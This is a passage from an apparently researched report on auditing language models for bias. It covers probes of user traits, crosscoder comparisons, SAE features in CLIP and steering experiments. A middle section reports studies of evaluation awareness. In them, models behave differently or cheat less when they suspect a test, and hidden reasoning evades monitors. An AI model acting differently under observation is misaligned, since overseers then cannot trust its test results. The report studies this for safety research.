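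The researchers could not find a suitable collection of conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had language models generate 13,900. For a male user, for example, the instruction asked for a conversation that reflected the user's gender. GPT-4 then guessed the traits from the conversations, and its guesses matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not judge education reliably.

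To read a trait, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. A probe turned these into a probability,

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, ⟨x, θ⟩ is the sum of their products, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each category, such as "older adult", had its own probe, trained to separate it from the other categories of the same trait.

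The researchers also trained a second set of probes, which they called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot answers. They steered the model with both kinds while it answered 30 questions per trait. The steering counted as a success if GPT-4 could match each of two answers to its setting, for example "female" or "male".

| Trait | Accuracy of reading probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
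| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading the traits, with accuracies of 91% to 96%, but better at changing the answers. An auditor who picks the most accurate probe may therefore miss the direction that most affects the chatbot's behaviour.

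All the accuracies in the table come from invented conversations. When 19 volunteers chatted with the system, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The drop from the earlier figures is probably partly due to the training data. A language model told to make a user's gender show is likely to fall back on stereotypes, which real people asking for an exercise plan may not fit. The sample was also small, young and highly educated.

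A wrong guess about the user could still be informative about the chatbot. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses for a party to one man, and the dashboard showed that it was treating him as a woman. For an audit, it is arguably more useful for the dashboard to show the chatbot's guess accurately than to be right about the user, since the chatbot's advice depends on that guess.

Steering revealed some worrying behaviour. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A volunteer who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got eight days after moving the same setting towards "low", and a woman reported better answers after setting her gender to male. In each case, someone had set the trait by hand at a fixed strength. Chen and colleagues did not measure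 how often the chatbot does this to people who merely sound poor.

### Comparing the features of two models

Chen and colleagues chose their four traits in advance. Another approach is to compare a new model with a familiar one and examine only the differences, as programmers do with two versions of a file. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applies this approach to models from different companies.

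Their tool, a crosscoder, is an SAE that has one dictionary for two models. Feature i adds a direction dᵢᴬ to the rebuilt activations of model A and a direction dᵢᴮ to those of model B. Its relative size in A is

Rᵢᴬ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

which is near 1 if the feature belongs to A alone and near 0.5 if the models share it. Ordinary training favours shared features, because they reduce the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model, and fixed the other model's direction at zero for those features.

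The first comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found another feature for alignment with the party in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

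Steering confirmed that the two main features affect what the models write. Qwen normally refuses to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Turning the party feature up made it produce something like propaganda, and turning the feature down made it give a more truthful answer. Another language model's ratings of answers to 30 prompts showed the same pattern. Steering Llama with the feature had almost no effect. Llama still contains information about the party's positions but has no matching direction for them.

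These political features are limited evidence that audits can discover unknown problems, because Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find them from earlier research, and anyone who asks Qwen about Tiananmen Square can see the refusal. A better example is a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known about. When they strengthened the feature, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The feature does not concern protected traits, but a comparison that can find an unexpected copyright rule might also find an unexpected rule about a religion.

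Most features that the crosscoder marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some had clear and sensitive subjects, such as the Falun Gong religious movement in Qwen and conflicts involving Native Americans in Llama, but steering with them had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen and then testing every candidate.

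The results also depend on chance and on how much of the dictionary the researchers reserve. All five crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen found the broad party feature, and four found the American exceptionalism feature, but only two or three found the narrower features about China. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed the Taiwan feature.

### "Social neurons" in image-text models

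An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used an SAE to study CLIP. They also studied two larger models, InternVL2 and LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures. They looked for what they call "social neurons", which are features in this report's terms. They trained the SAE on photographs of faces without gender, age or race labels, and used labels only afterwards to pick out features.

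To pick a feature for women, for example, they keep every feature that is active on at least 90% of the pictures of women, discard any that is also active on at least 90% of the pictures of men, and choose the remaining feature with the highest average activation on the pictures of women. For age and race, a feature must be active on less than 90% of the pictures of each other group.

The rule is simple and easy to automate, but it does not require a large difference between groups. A feature active on 91% of women and 89% of men would pass, and could be selected if its average activation on women was high, while a feature active on 80% of women and no men would fail.

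To suppress the chosen features, An and colleagues set them to zero, rebuilt the activations with the SAE, and blended the result with the original activations, giving the rebuilt version a weight of 0.6. They then used CLIP to retrieve pictures matching neutral captions and measured the gender imbalance among the top 1,000 faces. For captions about occupations, suppressing the features in CLIP's image half lowered the imbalance score from 33.5 to 21.5, and suppressing them in the text half lowered it to 16.2. For captions about activities, suppressing them in the image half made no difference.

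As a control, they suppressed random features instead. The table gives the skew that remained in CLIP's image half after each treatment.

| Skew measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Age | 95.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 94.9 |
| Race | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 55.8 |

Switching off the age and race features had the effects their names suggest, but switching off the gender features reduced gender skew barely more than switching off random ones, and slightly less than switching off the age features. An and colleagues conclude that the targeted features consistently beat random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the gender result. The improvement in gender balance from treating the image half probably comes mostly from passing pictures through an SAE trained on faces, which discards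 other information. In the text half, the gender features were more specific and left other biases almost unchanged.

On InternVL2, the researchers counted the questions that the model answered "yes" significantly more often for one gender, such as whether the person in the picture can work under pressure. Suppressing the features cut this count by 40–50% but also lowered general performance by 4 to 10 points. A stronger intervention lowered performance far more. When CLIP used only the rebuilt activations of its image half, its accuracy on a simple ten-category picture test fell from 99.5% to 59.1%.

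The choice of training pictures also affected what the features meant. An SAE trained on photos of celebrities produced a "female" feature that also responded to hairstyle. Ten of the main SAE's 25 age features leaned towards one gender. Suppressing such a feature could affect people for reasons not covered by its label.

### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

An SAE can only show an auditor the features in its dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. They suspect they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model.

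Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The researchers checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million working features. A concept would need to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have that even chance. Nobody tested the rule on groups of people, but a small religious or ethnic minority could well be mentioned less often than that. Audits may therefore be least reliable for the groups that output testers are also likely to forget.

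Just as CLIP recognised San Francisco without a neuron for it, a model can represent a concept without a dedicated feature, by combining several broader ones. A feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. A model could likewise represent a minority through features for a region, a language and a style of dress, none of which would look sensitive on its own.

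Larger dictionaries can also split one concept into several features. Near the point the researchers examined, the smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. If a feature for a religion splits in the same way, an auditor who switches off only one of the resulting features may wrongly conclude that the religion has little effect on the model.

### Labels taken from the wrong kind of text

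Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on ordinary text without user-assistant conversations, and took the examples that illustrate each feature from similar sources, although Claude is designed for such conversations. When they asked Claude questions such as how it felt, the active features included one for ghosts and souls and one for AI that threatens humanity. They urge caution in interpreting these features, because Claude might use the second simply to explain that it is harmless. Feature labels can mislead in the same way when an auditor moves from web pages to specialised documents, as Ahsan and Wallace found with clinical notes.

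A feature's label can also describe only its strongest activations, as with CLIP's Africa neuron. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes posted online, most activations of the study's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature responds more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions, and that weaker activations of their hate features can correspond to subtler discrimination than the racist rants that activate them most strongly.

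Features in image models are harder still to label. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested such features in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They trained three kinds of SAE on three image models, using three collections of photographs, mostly of birds and everyday things. They divided each picture into a grid of sixteen squares and had a model caption every square. A language model read the caption and activation for each square in five pictures that strongly activated a feature, then guessed what the feature stood for. It used that guess to predict the activations in ten other pictures, half of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect score is 1.

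All 27 combinations rebuilt the original activations well, accounting for at least 89% of their variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. A similar test on text features gave about 0.15, so these scores are not unusually low. Still, they show that an SAE can pass the usual technical check and have features that are hard to explain. The scores had little relation to another popular measure, which rates a feature by how similar its top pictures are, so an auditor's choice of the best SAE could depend on the measure used.

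The captions may be part of the problem. Chiaburu and colleagues asked for descriptions of texture, shapes and colours, so a feature for headscarves might be labelled as draped fabric. They checked their score against 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62, but this was based on two features and 14 pictures, and the plausible range is 0.13 to 0.87. Their SAEs also worked on small patches of a picture, and they note that SAEs trained on whole pictures have done better on the similarity measure. An and colleagues' features may therefore be clearer, though the evidence for their labels was mainly the top pictures for each feature.

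### Subjects that nobody looks up

Even with an SAE, people decide which features to examine. Templeton and colleagues started from prompts about subjects they already had in mind. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic labels to pick out features that seemed concerning, so they could have missed a harmful feature with a bland label.

Probes depend even more on the researcher's categories. Chen and colleagues dropped their non-binary category because the invented conversations and the resulting probes conflated being non-binary with sexual orientation. They also had no probe for ethnicity, and some volunteers asked for both categories. An and colleagues searched only for gender, age and race, but not religion, disability or body weight, although Goh and colleagues had found neurons for all of these in CLIP five years earlier.

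Chen and colleagues learned of some biases they had not anticipated, including the shortened holiday. They had supplied the probe for socioeconomic status, but a volunteer had the idea of changing the setting partway through planning a trip.

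## Three views of what an internal finding is worth

Suppose that two months before a company plans to release a model, an auditor finds a feature in it that links Muslims to terrorism, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet. The company could treat the feature as a fault, ignore it unless the model's outputs are biased, or ask its testers to look into it. Researchers have defended versions of all three. Most of them would use both internal and output evidence, but they disagree about which to rely on when the two conflict and whether either is enough on its own.

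### Look inside first

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading commercial models had mostly used inputs and outputs alone. Applied to sensitive concepts, the case for looking inside goes roughly like this:

1. Output tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried.
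2. A model can pass those tests and still be biased, especially if its developer knows the tests in advance or the model recognises them.
3. A model's internals hold evidence about inputs that nobody tried, including evidence that a fault is absent.
4. Developers can let outside auditors look inside without leaking the model.

Casper and colleagues argue only that output tests are insufficient. The main reason to go further and look inside a model first is that an auditor can search its features before anyone knows what people will use it for.

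A simple calculation supports premise 1. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 uses, and testers try 10,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that they see the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, testers who run 10,000 tests will probably not see it, but a product with ten million uses a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

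But red-teamers don't choose inputs at random. If they find a kind of input on which the behaviour is a hundred times more common, they have a 63% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests and will almost certainly see it in 10,000. Casper and colleagues answer that testers have to guess which inputs are relevant, and that such guesses have missed failures like backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. That is a good answer for strange triggers, but it is less convincing for race or religion, which any competent tester will think of. It is somewhat more convincing for unexpected associations, such as CLIP's link between body weight and "confident".

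The calculation also applies only to rare events, and a lot of bias is a small but constant difference. If a model recommends 50% of one group's applicants and 45% of another's, no single answer looks wrong, but a test with about 1,600 applications from each group would detect the gap roughly four times in five. Random testing is therefore poor at catching an occasional slur but fairly good at catching steady discrimination, if the testers have picked the right groups and a realistic set-up.

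#### Models that suspect a test

Casper and colleagues support premise 2 by noting that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning stays biased. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model, for example, looked even-handed until they changed its instructions. Developers who know the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the fault.

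Since then, the worry has shifted towards the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show that the test results are wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

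*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked inside the model to try to find out how often its suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

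In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line at the top, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

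Research at OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Output tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is because the model has misunderstood what the testers want.

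Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that more testing cannot solve this in general. Write a model's behaviour as

π(a | x, r)

which is the probability of action a given the input x and the setting r, where r is either "test" or "real use". Testers see x and a, but only in the test setting. A model that behaves well in both settings and one that behaves well only in tests will give them identical records, however many tests they run. The argument depends on the model being able to tell the settings apart, so Santos-Grueiro tried training that ability away in open models. The training reduced the bad behaviour, but in some cases a probe could still read the setting from the model's activations afterwards. That result is awkward for anyone who relies on internals, since the internal signal remained after the behaviour it was supposed to predict had been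 suppressed.

These results come from alignment audits and agent tasks, and they may matter less for bias. In a test with paired résumés, the model sees one ordinary-looking résumé at a time, which need not contain any sign of a test. Karvonen and Marks found that bias appeared only once they added realistic details, but those details could have just given the models more to react to.

#### How much a look inside can rule out

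Casper and colleagues illustrate premise 3 with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. To check whether a model panders to people's politics, an auditor can look for examples in a collection of conversations, but finding none proves little. Alternatively, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model seems to have nothing to base the pandering on. The same reasoning would apply to a user's religion.

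Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team is much less optimistic about this kind of reassurance. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that interpretability may well show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little." The gaps in SAE dictionaries are one reason to agree. Likewise, a classifier that finds nothing rules out only the kind of signal it could have read. Chen and colleagues' probes also read gender and social class from an open chatbot so easily that an auditor of sensitive traits will rarely get the reassuring result.

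Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and they also suggest attacking the activations directly. Some failures are easier to provoke by altering the model's internal state, where concepts appear in a more abstract form, than by using text. If a model behaves well even then, that is evidence about how it would behave on a wide range of inputs that nobody has tried. Most of the support they cite comes from image models. However, an attacker can push the activations to places that no real input would reach, as may have happened when Tripathy and Buckmann enlarged a racial gap up to fortyfold. A failure under such an attack therefore doesn't necessarily show a fault that any user will meet.

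It would be easy for a developer to reject premise 4 by pointing to trade secrets.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with the same problem. A developer could run the auditor's code on its own servers and return only the results, or have auditors work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They admit that designing a system for remote audits is an open problem, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. They also expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires otherwise.

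### Judge the model by its behaviour

The opposing view starts from the people whom a model might harm:

1. Models harm people through their outputs.
2. Output tests measure those outputs directly, without a theory of how the model works.
3. A model needs sensitive concepts for harmless work, so finding one is weak evidence of harm.

Premise 1 is less obvious for a model like CLIP than for a chatbot. CLIP outputs a list of numbers, which another company may use to run a search engine or filter pictures. CLIP's developer cannot test a product that nobody has built yet. One could answer that the company building the product should test it, and that an association in CLIP does no harm until a product uses it. But that leaves the testing to companies that may know little about the model.

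*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends something close to premise 2. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, and that such an audit needs the least access, lets auditors examine a system before it does harm, and works on any kind of model. It adds that AI systems, unlike human decision-makers, are easy to query repeatedly. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, but it describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

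Given the experiments on test awareness, "guaranteed" is too strong. Testers also often read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) raises this concern on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

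The objection is weaker for bias, though. Hidden reasoning makes it harder to learn why a model treats two groups of applicants differently, but testers can still find out whether it does by comparing how often it rejects each group. If models recognise tests, developers can make the tests more like real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

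Premise 3 is the most direct challenge to representation audits. A model that helps a teacher recognise signs of child abuse has to represent abuse, and a moderation tool has to represent slurs to remove them. Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text using neurons that respond to it. Goh and colleagues accepted that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced.

An auditor might answer that the worrying findings are links, such as the one between Islam and terrorism, and not concepts. But some links help a model recognise prejudice, so the auditor still has to sort the harmful from the useful. An invented example shows how much work that could be. Suppose an audit flags 300 features as worrying, and 6 of them later turn out to be involved in harm. The audit's precision, meaning the share of its warnings that were right, is

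6 / 300 = 2%

The other 294 warnings were false alarms. If each feature takes a day to investigate, the company spends 50 days for every real problem. If it removes all 300 without investigating, it may damage 294 harmless behaviors.

Still, 2% could be a good result. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the model's dictionary has 16,384 features and only 8 are ever involved in harm. Someone picking features at random would be right about 0.05% of the time, so the audit does about 40 times better than chance and finds 6 of the 8. Spending fifty days on this is worthwhile if the harm is serious. But it is fairer to compare the audit with output testing, which might have found the same six problems in less time.

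### Treat a finding as a lead

A third group of researchers would use internal tools to decide what to test. The reasoning is:

1. Internal tools are good at turning up concepts that nobody thought to specify.
2. Once an auditor can put the concept into words, ordinary tests can check it.
3. Internal tools are not reliable enough to settle the question alone.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw the first two premises from disappointing results in which SAEs had done worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts and steering models. They point out that in all those tasks, the researchers knew the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when the concept is what researchers are trying to find, as in "what affects this model's hiring decisions?" The concept can be familiar, as long as the researcher could not have said in advance that it was the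 one that mattered.

One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. A language model can then mark which headlines are about that subject, and the researchers can use ordinary statistics to check whether those headlines do get more clicks. This check doesn't use the SAE, so if one of its features was unreliable, the hypothesis fails and the researchers have only lost some time. When an SAE is used as a detector, however, its mistakes become errors in the results.

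The procedure can also help auditors find features they would not have thought to look up. An auditor of a hiring model could pick out the features that best predict rejection without first deciding to look at race or religion. But the procedure requires a set of decisions to predict, so it works only for tasks the auditor has already had the model perform.

This evidence is also hard to use in support of representation audits, because the headline study used an SAE to analyze texts rather than to audit a model. In another example, researchers applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. That is a valuable discovery about a sensitive subject, but it came from studying the answers. Peng and colleagues do have an example from inside a working model, which had a "rabbit" feature active before it wrote the line of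 verse ending in that word. So far, their case shows that SAEs can find unexpected patterns, but it is weaker evidence that an audited model's own activations are the best place to look.

Another view is that the most important problems involve known concepts. This is partly true for sensitive traits, since the list of protected groups is known. But testers usually don't know which group a model will treat differently, in which task, or how.

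#### When the check itself can fail

Someone who favours looking inside first could object that premise 2 makes the final decision depend on output tests again. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, its testers will dismiss a correct warning. This is a real weakness, but a defender of the premise can reply that testers with a lead are no longer searching at random. If they learn from it which inputs make a one-in-100,000 behaviour a hundred times more common, they are in the favourable position of the red team described earlier.

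Leads also become more trustworthy with each round of checking. If output tests confirm 90% of the 6 harmful features among the 300 invented ones, and wrongly confirm 5% of the 294 harmless ones, about 5 harmful and 15 harmless features will be confirmed on average. Precision rises from 2% to about 27%. A second round with the same error rates would raise it to about 87% if its errors were independent of the first round's, but the two rounds together would miss roughly one harmful feature in five. In practice the errors would probably not be fully independent, because a model that detects one test may detect the next.

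The people who build the tools are fairly candid about premise 3. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models now rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where progress can be measured.

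A defender of internal audits could fairly argue that the tools' reliability should be compared with that of output testing. Lindsey's reason for urgency is that reading outputs may catch less in future. An imperfect internal check can also be useful alongside an imperfect output test if the two tend to miss different things, and Santos-Grueiro recommends combining them for much the same reason.

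#### What developers do before release

Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent publications contain elements of all three views. For bias, both companies mostly test behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes standard evaluations of how the models handle requests involving user wellbeing, bias and other sensitive areas. OpenAI's name tests for GPT-5.6 also compare answers.

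To check for test awareness in Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examines the model's internals for the belief that it is being tested, not for what it associates with a religion or a race. Anthropic then uses the finding to judge how far to trust the output tests, which none of the three views quite covers. cheema essentially complains that Anthropic had a lead and did not follow it up by measuring behaviour.

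### Questions that evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how many false alarms a company should put up with to prevent one serious harm. Much of the rest depends on facts:

1. Does a sensitive concept inside a model change its decisions on ordinary inputs? If it seldom does, most internal warnings will be false alarms.
2. Do models whose representations score worse for bias also treat people worse in use? If they do, an auditor could compare models before anyone has chosen a task for them.
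3. Did the associations in CLIP's neurons later appear in systems that people built on CLIP?
4. Do activations ever reveal a problem that a model's outputs conceal, and how often do such signals turn out to matter?
5. When researchers try internal tools and output tests on the same model, which find more, and at what cost?

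## Does a sensitive concept inside a model change its decisions?

A sensitive concept inside a model sometimes changes its decisions, but the largest effects tend to come from experiments least like ordinary use. Researchers can amplify a concept in a running model to see whether the answers change, or remove it to see whether the answers depended on it. Removal is closer to what an auditor wants to know. The most detailed experiments of both kinds concern hospital notes and job applications.

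### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace looked for their race feature in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. For each patient, they gave the probe the highest value each feature reached anywhere in one discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so in most cases the probe had to rely on other information in the text.

They measured how well the top feature separated the two groups by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient's summary scores higher on the feature than a randomly chosen white patient's. Random guessing would give 0.5. The feature scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, so it carries information about race but would misclassify many patients.

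Besides cocaine use and incarceration, the feature fired on gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. It also fired on preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients in the United States. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI.

Other labels, like the vehicle-repair one, also failed on clinical text. A feature labelled as highway development fired on terms related to blood flow and dialysis, apparently because of words like "bypass". Another, labelled as stock management, fired on scheduling and discharge. For each feature, Ahsan and Wallace gave a language model ten clinical passages that activated it and ten that did not, and had the model write a new label.

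Next, they asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the feature for Black patients raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to state the patient's race, and between 78% and 100% of the outputs named the race the steering was meant to produce.

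None of the explanations the models wrote under steering gave race as a reason. In one example, the steered model cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace knew that race caused the change because they had altered nothing else, but a doctor reading the explanation could not have known.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on 100 separate patients. They divided the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become, which favours the strength that produces the most predictions of belligerence without producing nonsense. The white feature is also an imperfect control. In the middle layers, they found no feature that responded only to white people, because the candidates also fired on phrases like "white blood cell". They used a later layer instead, where a change has fewer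 remaining layers to affect.

They also didn't report the simplest follow-up, which is to write "African-American" or "white" into the same summary and ask about belligerence without steering. So the link between Black patients and belligerence is worth investigating, but nobody has shown that it affects these models' ordinary answers.

### What a feature can do and what it ordinarily does

Some simple notation helps to explain the problem. Let s be how far a model's activations lie along some direction, and let m(s) be how strongly the model leans towards "yes". If two groups of people sit at s₁ and s₂ on average, the direction's effect on ordinary decisions is roughly

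m(s₁) − m(s₂)

Steering measures something else:

m(s + Δ) − m(s)

where the researcher chooses Δ. Suppose a push forty times the natural gap between the groups changes 40% of decisions. If the response is proportional to the push, the natural gap changes about 1%. If the response isn't proportional, the true figure could be higher or lower. It could even be zero, either because a small difference never tips the answer or because later layers cancel it. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model may be a case like this.

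A newer study of hiring shows how much the two quantities can differ. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction that represents a person's expertise. They used the subtraction method, contrasting sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by self-described beginners. Then they gave three models 111 résumés for an IT job and steered the models with this direction.

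| Share of candidates hired | Steered towards "beginner" | No steering | Steered towards "expert" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly can affect hiring. But when Fuentes and Mueller compared the candidates each model normally accepted and rejected, they concluded that only the Gemma models' decisions were sensitive to expertise in this sense. Steering Llama towards "beginner" more than halved its hiring rate, but its normal decisions relied on other attributes, so the steering results alone would have been misleading.

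The researchers also tested whether a person's background moves the activations along this direction. They asked professional questions and added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Race, gender and income all shifted the expertise score, but the effects varied by model. Gemma-2-2B scored white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers, which steering had raised and lowered, varied with income but hardly with race or gender. In hiring, too, the researchers found differences between groups inside the models where the output measures detected none.

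Fuentes and Mueller think this means that output tests underestimate the associations in a model. That is true if the goal is to measure the associations themselves, but the result is more ambiguous for someone worried about unfair decisions. The internal differences may be too small to matter, or they may affect something other than reading level, such as how ambitious the model's career advice is. Finding out would require another output test.

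Anthropic met a related difficulty when it tried to make a chatbot fairer through steering. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), its researchers turned 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down and tested the model on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures nine kinds of social bias. The model kept most of its general knowledge at steering strengths between −5 and 5, on a scale from −20 to 20, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

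Within the safe range, many features had effects that didn't match their labels. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic attributed this to a mismatch between the contexts in which a feature is active and the behaviour it produces.

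Turning up either of two features, one for "multiple perspectives and balance" and one for neutrality, tended to lower all nine bias scores. The first did so without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Neither feature concerns a sensitive trait, so someone who searched only for race, gender and religion would have missed both. In a small comparison on political questions, however, changing the prompt was about as precise as steering.

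Anthropic also warned that adding a feature to a model's activations may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical", meaning that no real input would produce them.

### Removing race from clinical decisions

Removing a feature avoids part of this problem, because it only takes away what was already present in the model's normal state. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients, asking Gemma-2 for case histories of cocaine abuse and two other conditions that strongly activate the feature. They compared setting the feature to zero with adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to avoid stereotypes.

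| Share of invented patients who were Black | Before | Anti-bias prompt | Feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

This is good evidence that the feature normally contributes to the stereotype, at least when a model makes up a patient. Some of the drop may come from rebuilding the activations with the SAE, as probably happened with the "social neurons" in image-text models.

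Ahsan and Wallace call this task somewhat contrived, and the results were much weaker when they gave the models real notes. They wrote a race into each note, made one Black and one white version, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also used 100 pairs of written cases in which the patient should receive pain medication. To compare the versions, they used the model's logits, the raw scores that it computes for possible next words:

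Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] for the Black version − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] for the white version

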